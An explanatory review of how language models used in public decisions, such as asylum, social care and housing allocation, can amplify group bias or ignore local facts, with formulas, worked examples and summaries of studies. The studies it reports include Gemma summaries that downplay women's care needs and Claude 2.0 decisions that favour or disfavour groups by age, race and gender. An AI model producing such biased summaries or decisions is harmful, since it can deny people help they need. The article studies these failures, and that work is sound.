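# Bias amplification and context blindness when language models are used in public policy decisions

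## What the two failures are and where governments use language models

A large language model is a computer system that learns from huge amounts of text how to continue a given text. This lets it answer questions, summarise files, rank options and recommend a course of action. ChatGPT and Gemini run on such models. Public bodies have begun to use these models on asylum interviews, social-care records, grant programmes and policy drafts, where the output can affect who gets public help.

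Critics fear two failures in particular. Bias amplification is a gap between groups in a model's output that is larger than the gap in the data or practice used for comparison. Context blindness is a failure to change a recommendation in the right way when locally relevant facts change, such as the law, the level of need, the budget or the history of a place. Demonstrating either failure requires a comparison, so both are harder to demonstrate than they sound.

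### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Jiao, Afroogh and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating LLM Ethics*, write the probability of a whole text as a product of such steps:

P(u₁, u₂, …, uₜ) = P(u₁) · P(u₂ | u₁) · … · P(uₜ | u₁, …, uₜ₋₁)

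Here u₁ is the first token, and P(u₂ | u₁) is the probability of the second token given the first. To write an answer, the software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. It usually picks with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers.

The prompt is the text that a user or agency supplies. For a benefits claim, the prompt might contain an instruction to summarise, the claimant's file and an extract from the rules. If the prompt leaves out a local fact, and the agency has not connected the model to a database or search tool, the model can rely only on patterns from its training text.

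Developers shape those patterns in two stages. They first train the model on a very large body of text, adjusting its internal numbers until its predictions fit that text. The model learns social regularities along with grammar. For example, if most nurses in the text are women, "she" becomes more likely than "he" after a sentence about a nurse. Developers then tune the model. In fine-tuning, they continue training it on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate answers, and further training makes the kinds they rate highly more likely. Jiao and colleagues judge that this method helps against social bias but may introduce new biases and can make a model overcautious.

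Bias can therefore enter at several points. In *Addressing Bias in Generative AI*, Wei, Kumar and Zhang (2025) trace bias to the training data, to the algorithms (which may skew results even when the data seem balanced) and to the people who label data and decide which users to design for.

### How much governments use them

The most detailed counts come from the United States. *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), from Congress's audit office, GAO, found that 11 agencies' reported uses of generative AI, which includes language models, rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts more than 3,600 uses of all kinds of AI at 41 agencies in 2025, up 69% in a year. Nearly 60% of those with a known status were still at the pilot stage or earlier.

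Agencies labelled 445 of the 2025 uses "high-impact", meaning that the output serves as the principal basis for an outcome. The previous year's test also covered systems that significantly influence an outcome. Brookings found 32 uses that were flagged the previous year but not in 2025, more than half of them because the agency said the system was not the principal basis for a decision. A language model that summarises a file for an official, who then decides, could easily fall outside the 2025 test even if the summary sways the decision. More than 85% of the high-impact systems already in operation lacked some of the required information about how the agency was managing the risks.

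Agencies compile these inventories themselves and leave some systems out. CalMatters' *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026) reported in June that the state had found six high-risk systems in use, a year after reporting none. Governments also keep adding new uses. FedScoop's *HUD eyes AI tool to review grant spending. Housing advocates have concerns* (2026) described a US housing department system, due to start at the end of September, that would analyse every cheque a grant recipient writes. Housing and technology experts worried about politicisation and the effect on small recipients. In the same month, the US government launched America.gov, a public portal that runs on the Gemini and Grok models. TechRadar's *I tried America.gov, the new AI-powered front door to the US government* describes the portal, which answers questions for now, though the government eventually wants it to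 handle passports and Medicare.

### Three kinds of policy decision

One use is **judging one person's case**, where an official applies rules to decide, for example, whether someone qualifies as a refugee or for home care. In October 2026, *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, by the campaign group Open Rights Group, reported that the UK Home Office was using two generative AI tools in every asylum decision, one to summarise the case and one to search policy.

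When more people qualify for housing than there are homes available, someone has to decide who goes first. Los Angeles County's homelessness prevention unit uses statistical forecasting, not a language model, to find people to contact before they lose their housing. America's Essential Hospitals' *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence to Prevent Homelessness in Los Angeles County* describes a randomised trial of the programme, with results due in early 2027. Researchers have tried language models on a similar problem. *Street-Level AI* (2025) compared models' rankings of homeless households with two standard bureaucratic methods.

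**Choosing policies or budgets for a place.** These decisions don't involve an individual applicant. Peters (October 2026) reported in *Whitehall 'exploring' using AI to help intervention decisions* that the UK government was considering AI to help assess councils against the risk indicators for intervention, in which central government steps in at a troubled local authority. In *What Would an LLM Do?*, Le Coz, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose homelessness policies for four cities, and they report that their results are informing policy discussions there.

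Evidence about one kind of decision transfers poorly to another. A tribunal can reopen a refused applicant's file, and the file may contain a right answer. When a model ranks households, each one that moves up pushes another down, so the model can harm people whose own files it scored reasonably. A city's budget may have no single right answer.

### Frontline officials and local justice

The people who make the first two kinds of decisions are mostly frontline officials, such as caseworkers, triage nurses and school administrators, whom the political scientist Michael Lipsky called street-level bureaucrats. They have some discretion in applying policy to individuals, and they apply it differently from one another. *Discretionary Trees* (2023), a study of homelessness caseworkers, gives several reasons from Lipsky for these differences: overwork, too little time and information, and agency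 goals that are ambiguous or conflict with the official's own.

Discretion also has a defensible purpose. It lets an official override the priority list when the household at the top would gain less from a place than the household below it. Pokharel and Das (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, compared a mathematical model of such overrides with records from a homelessness service. Overrides became more common when recent departures had freed scarce housing, and less common when the system was congested. So at least some of the apparent inconsistency follows local conditions that the official priority rule leaves out.

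The rules also vary, and a rule that is fair for allocating kidneys may not be fair for allocating flats. The social theorist Jon Elster used the term "local justice" for the principles that particular institutions and communities settle on when they share out scarce goods or burdens. *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Societal Resources* (2021) gives organ donation bodies and draft boards as examples, and contrasts their working rules with general theories such as utilitarianism. The paper also warns that a series of decisions that each look just locally may add up to serious harm for one group.

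That warning implies that reducing one of the two failures may worsen the other. A model that follows local practice closely will pick up any prejudice in it. Applying one uniform standard everywhere may avoid that prejudice but also lose the local knowledge.

### Bias amplification and its lookalikes

Suppose a housing office has been approving 60 of every 100 applications from long-settled residents and 50 of every 100 from recent arrivals. It then tries a language model on similar files. The figures below are invented.

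| | Long-settled residents approved | Recent arrivals approved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past practice | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| Model that reproduces the bias | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| Model that amplifies it | 65% | 40% | 25 points |
| Model that is only inconsistent | 55% | 55% | none on average |

In the last row, the same file may get a yes on Monday and a no on Tuesday, but over many runs the errors favour neither group. This inconsistency is unfair to the person who applied on Tuesday, but it calls for a different remedy from bias. A model can have both faults, and a careless test can confuse them. If a researcher runs a file once with each of two names and the answers differ, chance might explain the difference. Only repeated runs, or a large number of files, can distinguish bias from chance.

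How the model is judged also depends on the baseline. If recent arrivals in this office had the greater need, the old 10-point gap was already unjust, and a model that copies it does harm without amplifying the bias. A model that narrowed the gap to 5 points would still be biased.

Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, show that the relative disparities prioritisation produces between groups become large as resources run short. Suppose the top 100 households on a ranked list include 60 from one group and 40 from another, and the top 20 include 15 and 5. The first group gets one and a half times as many homes as the second when there are 100 to give out, and three times as many when there are only 20, even though the ranking is the same. An evaluator who compared a new model in a year with few homes to the old system in a year with many could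 therefore blame the model for a gap caused by the budget.

### Context blindness

An everyday example is an adviser who recommends taking the bus to work, even in a town with no buses. In housing policy, rent vouchers help a lot where many flats are empty but do little where none are. If an official changes the vacancy rate in the prompt from 8% to almost zero and the model still ranks vouchers first for the same reasons, its answer fails to account for the most important fact.

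The words "in the right way" matter in this definition because some recommendations should stay the same across cities. Opening shelters on a freezing night, for example, makes sense in most cities. A changed answer also doesn't prove that a model is sensitive to context. A model might change its advice when the prompt names Johannesburg instead of Barcelona, even with every relevant fact held fixed, and the change could come from a stereotype about the city. A test of context blindness therefore needs someone to specify beforehand which facts should change the answer and in which direction, and local experts may not agree on that.

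Context blindness is separate from bias between groups. A model could treat every ethnic group in a city identically and still recommend a scheme that the city has no legal power to run.

### Where the pairing of the two terms comes from

In their survey of earlier work, Le Coz and colleagues credit Jiao and colleagues with systematically documenting the risks of language models in high-stakes policy domains, including "bias amplification and context blindness". They also cite Wei and colleagues for evidence that language models can perpetuate social biases in resource allocation. Neither cited work contains the evidence that Le Coz and colleagues attribute to it.

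The review by Jiao and colleagues covers 192 papers on the ethics of language models, selected from 456 relevant search results. Its case studies concern health care, academic research, education, business, and ethics and religion, but not public policy decisions. It states that models can inherit and amplify biases from their training data. It also describes an experiment in which researchers gave models the headlines of real news articles, had them write the stories, and compared the results with the originals. The generated stories showed significant bias against women and Black people. The original articles provide a baseline, which a claim of amplification needs, but writing news is very different from deciding a housing application. The review also mentions a study of ChatGPT's fairness in education, criminology, finance and health care, without giving its results.

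The phrase "context blindness" does not appear in the review. The nearest idea in it is "contextual hallucination", where a model gives correct information that does not suit the situation, such as an advanced medical procedure in reply to a basic health question. The review also recommends that auditors adapt their checks to local values and regulations. Both points are sensible, but neither is a finding about how models handle local facts in policy. When the review appeared in *AI and Ethics*, Afroogh (2025), in *New Publication*, summarised its 13 ethical dimensions and main lessons without mentioning policy decisions.

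Wei and colleagues set out a research agenda for scholars of business information systems and report no experiment. Near the end of the paper, in a passage about decision-support software inside organisations, they suppose that a biased risk model might influence project approvals, investments or the allocation of resources, and they ask how to prevent this. The example is a hypothetical about managers, and the passage has no data on welfare or housing.

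The pairing of bias amplification and context blindness is best read as Le Coz and colleagues' own summary of two reasonable worries. Based on data from their four-city study, they tentatively suggest that models may show a "context-blind rigidity". But the two sources they cite for the pairing contain very little evidence that language models amplify bias or ignore local facts in public decisions.

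### Compared with what?

Better evidence exists elsewhere, but what each kind can show depends on what it compares. Theory can show how amplification might arise, but not how often it does. Experiments that change only a person's group compare a model with itself, so they can reveal a gap in its outputs but not whether officials' own gap is wider. Ranking studies can use caseworkers' actual choices as the baseline, though those choices may be biased too. When researchers test policy recommendations against local experts, they also need to know how often the experts agree with one another, since a model that matches half of one expert's choices may be doing as well as a second expert would. Studies of officials can compare decisions made with and without a model's advice. For a system in use, the natural baseline is the process it replaced, if anyone measured that process. Court records, such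 as those on the humanities grants that US officials cancelled with a model's help, show in detail what people did with an output but seldom what they would have done without it. A trial of a remedy needs to measure both failures before and after, because fixing one may worsen the other.

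## How a model could amplify bias or ignore local context: the theory

Researchers measure bias amplification with a subtraction. For two groups, A and B, and a favourable outcome such as an approval:

amplification = (A's rate − B's rate in the model's output) − (A's rate − B's rate in the reference data)

For the amplifying model in the invented housing office above, the result is (65 − 40) − (60 − 50) = 15 percentage points. *BRIDGE the Gap* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this form to study software that marks school science tests. A positive result means the model widened the gap, a result near zero means it kept the gap about the same, and a negative result means it narrowed or reversed the gap.

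The same paper breaks the number down by type of error:

amplification = (wrong approvals in A − wrong approvals in B) + (wrong refusals in B − wrong refusals in A)

Each term is a share of everyone in the group. A model's decision counts as "wrong" whenever it differs from the reference decision, even if it corrects an old injustice.

### Where the measure came from

The measure began in image recognition. In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) trained a model to label what people in photographs were doing and whether they were men or women. Women did the cooking in 66% of the training pictures of cooking. When the model labelled new pictures as cooking, it labelled the cook as a woman 84% of the time. The average amplification across all activities was 5 percentage points, though fewer than half of the activities showed any.

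In *Directional Bias Amplification*, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) found several faults in this measure. In one image collection, men appeared in 56% of the pictures with ovens, so the 2017 measure treated ovens as linked to men. But men made up about 71% of the people in the collection, so ovens appeared with women more often than chance would predict. The trained model strengthened the link between ovens and women, and the measure recorded this as a fall in bias. Their replacement accounts for each group's overall share. It also separates two effects that the older measure combined: a person's group changing the predicted outcome, which is usually the concern in public decisions, and the outcome changing the predicted group.

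Their paper also shows that measured amplification can depend heavily on the choice of cutoff or baseline. Zhao and colleagues' model labelled too many people as men. Moving its cutoff to correct the overall share of men reduced measured amplification from 0.040 to 0.001. The choice of baseline matters even more. When one language model filled in missing pronouns in sentences about occupations, the same outputs gave an amplification of 0.137 against an equal split between "he" and "she" and −0.125 against US labour statistics. COMPAS, a tool that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending, showed almost no amplification at most cutoffs, yet its false alarm rate differed greatly between two racial groups. Wang and Russakovsky consider other measures better suited to judging whether an allocation of resources is fair.

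Researchers have adapted the idea to language models in different ways. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) tests a model of medical text. It compares how a word's probability changes with the patient's described group against how the word's frequency in real notes differs between groups. It counts amplification when the two differences point in opposite directions. The paper's reasoning is that the model can't have inherited such a gap from the notes. Under the subtraction above, the same gap would count as a reversal, so two papers can use "amplification" for nearly opposite results.

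### Choosing the likeliest answer

Suppose officials have approved 60% of applications from one group and 40% from another, and the files contain nothing else that predicts the decision. A model would match the old decisions most often by approving everyone in the favoured group and no one in the other, which agrees with the officials 60% of the time. Approving people at random at each group's old rate would agree with them only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). So a system designed only for accuracy could turn a 20-point gap in approval rates into a 100-point gap.

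A setting called temperature (T) controls how random a language model's choice of words is. The software raises each option's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At T = 1 a 60/40 split stays 60/40, at T = 0.5 it becomes about 69/31, and as T nears zero it approaches 100/0. An agency that wants the same file to get the same answer every time has good reason to lower the temperature, but doing so may amplify any bias in the model's original probabilities.

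Outputs can be this lopsided even at the default settings. In *Generating the Modal Worker*, Van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025) had four models write over 1.5 million profiles of workers in 41 US occupations. In the typical occupation, every profile from DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium had the same gender, as did 99% of those from GPT-4 and 89% of those from Gemini 2.5. A job title alone is an extreme case of a file with little information, so these figures are weak evidence of how a model would handle a forty-page asylum file.

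Tuning can make the likeliest answer likelier still. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, consider a question on which 51% of human raters prefer one answer and 49% the other. If training does nothing but maximise the reward, the model ends up giving the majority's answer every time. Developers normally add a penalty for moving too far from the model's earlier behaviour, with a strength written β. The mathematical optimum is then:

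odds after tuning = odds before tuning × (raters' odds)^(1/β)

Suppose a model starts out evenly split between two answers and raters prefer one by 60 to 40, or odds of 1.5. With β = 1, the tuned model matches the raters. With β = 0.1, the odds become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and the minority's answer appears less than 2% of the time. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case "preference collapse". A different penalty they designed reduced the mismatch with the learned preferences by 29% in one small model and 41% in another, so the effect isn't an unavoidable result of tuning.

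These effects depend on uncertainty. When an applicant's file has enough information to settle the decision, the most likely answer is also the correct one, and a model that reproduces every reference decision does not amplify bias. The risk is therefore mainly in borderline cases and files with little information.

The risk is also greater for rare kinds of applicants. Training minimises the average error, so each group influences the model in proportion to its share of the examples. In the science tests that Wang and colleagues studied, high-scoring answers from pupils who were still learning English made up less than 1% of all answers. A model could mark nearly all of them too low with hardly any effect on its average error. A model might also underrate a benefits claimant who has a strong case but describes it in an unusual way.

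### How scarcity magnifies a small gap

The relative disparities that Moon and Guha linked to scarcity can arise from a small difference in scores, even if the model is perfectly consistent. Suppose two groups of equal size have scores that follow bell curves with the same spread, but group B's average is 0.2 standard deviations lower than group A's. This difference is small, since a random member of B still outscores a random member of A about 44% of the time.

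The office sets its cutoff midway between the two averages to serve half of all applicants, and 54% of A and 46% of B clear it. To serve only a tenth, it has to raise the cutoff to about 1.19 standard deviations above A's average and 1.39 above B's. The share of people above a cutoff falls quickly at that level, so the small gap between the averages excludes a much larger fraction of the B applicants who would otherwise qualify.

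| Share of all applicants served | A's rate | B's rate | B's rate as a share of A's | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54.0% | 46.0% | 85% | 8.0 points |
| 10% | 11.7% | 8.3% | 70% | 3.5 points |
| 1% | 1.3% | 0.7% | 59% | 0.5 points |

(The last two columns use unrounded rates.)

Personnel psychologists have long known this pattern. *Decision aids for addressing the validity-adverse impact trade-off* (Sackett, De Corte and Lievens, 2009) gives ratios of 0.84 and 0.69 for the same shift. These are slightly lower because the paper fixes the selection rate of the majority group rather than of all applicants. Under US employment guidance, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign of discrimination, so the same scoring system could pass in a year with many places and fail in a year with few.

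The table also shows a weakness in the amplification formula, which uses the difference in percentage points. As places run short, that difference shrinks even though B's relative chances get worse, so an evaluator who reported only the difference would conclude that scarcity had reduced the bias. The ratio can also mislead when numbers are small. Sackett and colleagues calculate that with 300 applicants, 60 of them from a minority group, and 30 places, the ratio falls below 0.8 by chance in 24% of cases, even with no underlying difference between the groups.

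Two groups can have the same average score and still fare differently. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (2020) shows that when fewer than half of the candidates succeed, the group whose scores vary less gets less than its share. If group A's scores have a standard deviation of 1 and group B's have 0.8, and a tenth of all applicants get help, then 12.5% of A and 7.5% of B succeed. A poorly documented group could gain or lose. If sparse records make its scores erratic, more of its members reach the cutoff by chance, but if they lead the model to give everyone in the group a middling score, few do.

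### When decisions become records

A past refusal may remain in an applicant's file, where an official can read it and a model can include it in a summary. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, argue that a biased early allocation can shape the data for later ones in this way, so that one negative judgement leads to more. MacQuillan, in *Public policymaking*, gives the example of a family that software labels "troubled". Social services then treat the family differently, and that treatment can seem to confirm the label. An office also rarely learns how a refused applicant would have done with help, so its records contain little that could correct a mistaken refusal.

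The loop widens the gap only if each round multiplies it by more than 1. At 1.2 per round, a 10-point gap grows to about 25 points after five rounds. If appeals or new evidence correct enough of the errors to lower the multiplier to 0.8, the gap shrinks to about 3 points over the same five rounds.

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) studied a related loop by repeatedly retraining a very small language model on biographies it had written. They then tested how well it identified the professions of real men and women. When each new biography started from the opening words of a real one, the gender gap on their scale rose from 13.2 to 19.4 over five rounds. When the model instead wrote whole biographies after seeing three examples, the gap rose to 18.8 in the second round and fell back to 13.5 by the fifth. By then the model's accuracy had dropped from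 80% to 72%, so the gap may have narrowed partly because the model was getting worse for everyone. In both versions, a standard measure of how well the model predicted its training text kept improving, so an agency that monitored only that measure would have missed the rise in bias. The experiment didn't involve official records, where people can add new facts between rounds.

### Many offices with one model

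Suppose five councils each wrongly refuse 10% of eligible applicants. If their errors are independent, an eligible person who applies to all five has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being refused everywhere. If all five use the same model and it wrongly refuses the same people each time, the chance is 1 in 10. The total number of wrong refusals is the same, but they fall on fewer people, each of whom is refused by all five councils.

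Kleinberg and Raghavan make the general argument in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), they show that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker but leave society worse off than independent, noisier judgements would, because everyone who uses the rule fails in the same cases.

Hiring records provide evidence from real decisions. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained records of 4 million job applications to 156 employers, all screened by one company's software, which scores people on how they play online games. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% got a negative recommendation every time, which is more than independent decisions would produce. In an earlier study that sent 83,000 applications to 108 large firms, the pattern of rejections was close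 to what independent decisions would produce. The screening software was not a language model, but the comparison suggests that when employers share a supplier, the same people can fare badly everywhere they apply more often than they would if employers screened separately.

Buying from different suppliers may not solve this. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Some of that correlation probably comes from the questions, since all forecasters tend to be wrong about surprising events. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that whether models agree "too much" depends on the baseline, including whether it allows for some questions being harder than others. For public offices, a natural baseline would be how often different officials make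 the same mistake on the same file.

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) reaches a more reassuring theoretical conclusion. It analyses a hiring market in which employers take advice from an algorithm, and finds that sharing one algorithm doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in that market. Overall welfare is a total, however, so it can stay high even if the same few people lose out every time.

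### Why a model might miss local facts

**The fact is not in the prompt.** The 60/40 arithmetic applies here too. When a prompt leaves the circumstances open, an idealised model's answer is an average over all the circumstances that fit:

P(answer | prompt) = sum over circumstances of P(answer | prompt, circumstances) × P(circumstances | prompt)

Suppose 70% of the relevant training text concerns cities with plenty of empty flats, where rent vouchers work well. If the prompt omits the vacancy rate, the model gives vouchers a 70% probability, and a model that always chooses the most likely answer will recommend them to every city. Missing information is the easiest cause to fix, because an official can add the vacancy rate to the prompt or the software can retrieve it from housing statistics.

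**The training text covers places and languages unevenly.** It may include thousands of documents on New York's shelter rules and none on a small town's. Retrieval can supply a written bylaw, but not unwritten local knowledge, such as which landlords turn away voucher holders.

Thin coverage of a language doesn't reliably mean more stereotyping in it. In *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines*, Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) asked six models to rate a new hire's personality, given only the person's sex. In Korean, Claude Opus 4.5 rated women as more emotional than men by 2.04 standard deviations, five times the gap of 0.41 between Korean women's and men's descriptions of themselves. In English, the model's gap was 1.49 and the human gap was 0.98. Rating a stranger is a different task from describing oneself, as the researchers stress, so the multiple is only a rough guide. The models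 built mainly for East Asian use often showed gaps well below the local human one. In *Lost in Translation* (2026), stereotyping scores across ten models were, if anything, higher in English than in other languages.

**Familiar policies may displace suitable ones.** A model is likely to suggest a policy that appears often in newspapers and think-tank reports, whether or not it suits the place. Budget recommendations for Spain and Germany, which a later section covers, may be an example. The closest evidence on the mechanism comes from *Faithful-Patchscopes* (2026), which tested four small models on a much simpler task, answering questions about colours. It found that an imbalance in how often the options occurred in training predicted biased answers. Each standard deviation of imbalance multiplied the odds of a biased answer by about 6 to 9, but the imbalance was only modestly useful for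 predicting which individual answers would be biased. Retrieving documents that discuss less famous options should help, but a search tool that ranks documents by popularity could bring the problem back.

**The fact is in the prompt but has too little influence.** In this case, adding more information may not be enough. In Choi and colleagues' test, large gaps remained even though the prompt stated that the candidate had already been hired, a sign of competence that usually weakens stereotypes in human judges. General instructions may do even less. *Lost in Translation* tested the effect of adding a sentence before the text stating that common stereotypes are false, and scores moved by less than 0.003. That test compared the probabilities the models assigned to sentences, so an instruction might have more effect on a written recommendation.

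Giving the model more detail about the person looks more promising. In *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026), five of seven models exaggerated the differences between groups when they received a short demographic profile, but only two did when they received a conversation. All seven still pulled individuals towards their group's average. The wording of the task may also matter. *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) found that group differences were mostly slight when models gave interpretations directly, but far larger than among humans when models predicted other people's interpretations. An official who asks what refugees from a certain country usually need may therefore get a more stereotyped answer than one who asks what this applicant's file shows. If a model still gives a fact too little weight after such changes, the remaining options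 are to retrain it or stop using it for that part of the decision.

### Why a model might reduce bias instead

Officials vary too, and a shared rule can remove some of that variation. Suppose one official approves 70% of applicants and another 50%, and neither treats recent arrivals differently from long-settled residents. If 80% of recent arrivals happen to go to the strict official and 80% of long-settled residents to the lenient one, then 54% of recent arrivals and 66% of long-settled residents succeed, a gap of 12 points without any prejudiced decision. Applying a single rule to everyone would close this gap. It would also end the unfairness of having an applicant's chances depend on who opens the file. But it might remove useful discretion, such as the overrides that Pokharel and Das found to follow the supply of housing.

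Tuning can reduce the bias a model learns from its data, and sometimes reverse it. In 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation that van der Linden and colleagues examined, the model gave most profiles the gender that is in the minority in the real occupation, and 20 of those reversals favoured women. Women are 20% of US software developers but 85% of those that Gemini invented. The researchers suspect that safety tuning overcorrected, but they didn't compare models before and after tuning. *AgentFairBench* (2026) reports a reversed gap in a hiring test, where one model selected 50% of candidates with names typical of white men and 65% of those with names typical of Black women. That was the only one of 34 comparisons in which the ratio of selection rates fell below 0.8, and it used 24 made-up profiles.

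The amplification formula is also misleading when a bias reverses. If a 10-point gap in favour of group A becomes a 20-point gap in favour of group B, the formula gives −30, which looks like a large reduction in bias even though the gap has doubled.

### What theory cannot settle

These mechanisms can work against each other in the same office. A model might remove the 12-point gap between strict and lenient officials but add 5 points by favouring the most likely answer when files contain little information, for a net fall of 7 points. With fuller files and more consistent officials, both effects would be smaller, and the net result could be an increase. The result also depends on how many applicants the budget can serve, whether old refusals stay in the file, and how the developer tuned the model. An office can use theory to decide which of these factors to measure, but not to predict the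 size or even the direction of the effect there.

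## Experiments that change only a person's group

In an identity-swap test, a researcher gives a model the same case twice and changes only the person's group, for example by turning "Mrs Smith" into "Mr Smith". If the outputs differ systematically, the model must be responding to the group, because nothing else has changed. The researcher needs many cases or repeated runs to rule out chance.

Social scientists used this method on people long before they used it on language models. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) describes a 1999 experiment in which one speaker phoned the same landlords in three varieties of American English. In mostly white areas, the speaker got substantially fewer appointments when using African American or Chicano English.

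The formal standard behind the test is counterfactual fairness. When the researcher sets the group, it amounts to this:

P(output | case details, group A) = P(output | case details, group B), for every possible output

It is easy to check whether changing a person's group changes a yes-or-no decision. Written summaries are harder to compare because two summaries of the same file almost never match word for word, so researchers compare features such as tone and word counts. The method also requires cases in which the group is irrelevant. In an asylum claim, nationality or sex can be part of the legal grounds for protection, so swapping them may change the right answer.

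### Care records with the gender changed

Of the tests described here, the one in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) is the closest to everyday public work. Rickman started with the records of 3,046 older people who received care from a London local authority between 2010 and 2020. The records included "pen portraits", in which social workers described a person's needs. Rickman kept portraits of 200 to 500 words and removed any that mentioned domestic violence or sex-specific body parts, because changing the pronouns in those would have changed the situation described. Rickman then used Meta's Llama 3 to tidy the spelling and write a second version of each portrait with the gender changed. After Rickman checked that the sentences in each pair matched in number and length, 617 people remained, 361 women and 256 men, with an average age of 82.5.

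Two models from 2024, Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, and two from 2019, Meta's BART and Google's T5, summarised both versions at six maximum lengths. This produced 617 × 2 × 4 × 6 = 29,616 summaries, or 14,808 pairs. *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* (2025), a press statement from the London School of Economics, where Rickman works, gives the number of pairs as 29,616, which is double the real figure.

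Rickman compared the summaries in three ways:

- **Tone.** Software scored how positive or negative each sentence was.
- **Themes.** Rickman counted terms about physical health, mental health and physical appearance, as well as subjective terms such as "rude".
- **Individual words.** A word counted as different only if it passed two statistical tests, one of them corrected for the large number of words tested.

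The software that scores tone can itself be biased. In an appendix to the working-paper version, Rickman tested three such programs on the original, unsummarised pairs. One scored the men's and women's versions differently even though only the gender had changed, so Rickman dropped it. The other two hardly agreed (correlation 0.09), which makes the word counts the stronger evidence.

| Terms in the summaries | Gemma, women | Gemma, men | Llama 3, women | Llama 3, men |
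|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
| Physical appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 | 1,854 | 1,844 |

Gemma used 5% more physical health terms and 8% more mental health terms for men than for women with identical records. Its tone was slightly more positive for women, by 0.007 on one scale from 0 to 1 and 0.042 on the other. In a service that allocates care by need, a more positive summary can put a person at a disadvantage by making them sound healthier.

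The differences in individual words mostly fit the same pattern. Gemma used "disabled" 18 times for men and once for women, "unable" 373 times for men and 276 for women, and "complex" 167 times for men and 105 for women. It used "despite", as in managing well despite an illness, 753 times for women and 478 times for men. Gemma also tended to open women's summaries by describing the document ("The text describes...") and men's by describing the person. Describing the document takes up words that could have named a condition. In one pair, the summary of an 84-year-old man living alone mentioned a complex medical history, poor mobility and the lack of a care package. When the same person was presented as a woman, the summary described her as independent and able to look after herself despite her limitations.

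These differences are real but modest on average. Gemma wrote 3,702 summaries for each gender, so "complex" appeared in at most 4.5% of the men's and 2.8% of the women's. A few words showed the opposite pattern, with "able" more common for men and "needs" more common for women. But leaving out a single condition could matter a great deal for an individual, and omissions seem to be the main problem. Rickman searched all the summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases in which a model had invented one.

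Llama 3 showed no significant gender difference in tone, themes or any individual word, while the other 2024 model showed the most differences. The 2019 models fell in between, so the newer models were neither better nor worse as a group. BART, one of the 2019 models, used "emotional" 33 times for women and 6 times for men, but "anxious" once for women and 30 times for men. Rickman also cites work that found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it summarised Wikipedia material, so its good result may be specific to this task.

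The study did not measure any care decisions. No social worker read the summaries, and an in-person assessment might correct a misleading first impression, though Rickman doubts that it would do so completely. The study also provides little evidence about what has happened to people in England because, as LSE notes, it is unclear which models councils use. Google replied that its teams would examine the findings and that Rickman had tested the first generation of Gemma when the third was already out, according to Technology Magazine's *Gender Biases in Google's AI Compromise Healthcare, LSE Says*. The magazine itself adds that Google has never suggested using Gemma for medical purposes. Google's point about versions is fair, but it also means that a council would need to repeat the test whenever its supplier changes the model.

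### Yes-or-no decisions

An earlier test covered a much wider range of decisions, but used invented people. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) tested Claude 2.0, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They used a language model to write 70 scenarios, each ending in a question where "yes" favored the person. Seventeen concerned government or law, including public housing, welfare benefits, work visas and parole. They then filled in each scenario with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five racial groups, which gave 9,450 prompts.

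They measured the gap in log odds, relative to a white man aged 60. If p is the probability of a "yes", then:

discrimination score = ln(p / (1 − p)) for the group − ln(p / (1 − p)) for a white man aged 60

A score of 0 means no difference. A score of +1 would raise a 50% chance of a "yes" to 73%.

Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and all the non-white groups over white men, and it disfavoured people over 60. When the prompt gave a name typical of a group instead of stating race and gender, the advantages were much smaller, and the one for Black people was no longer statistically significant. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that the people who rated answers during training may have had different preferences from the typical American voter, or that training against racism and sexism may have gone too far. An agency that checked only whether the model disadvantaged minorities would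 have missed that it disfavoured older people.

The same team tried to remove the gaps by adding instructions to the prompt. Two worked especially well: telling the model that the law forbids considering protected characteristics such as race, and telling it to decide as if those characteristics had been removed from the profile. Each lowered the average score to about 0.15, a score that would turn a 50% chance into about 54%. The decisions still had a correlation of about 0.92 with the original ones. The correlation matters because a model that answered "yes" to everyone would also show no gap, but would be useless.

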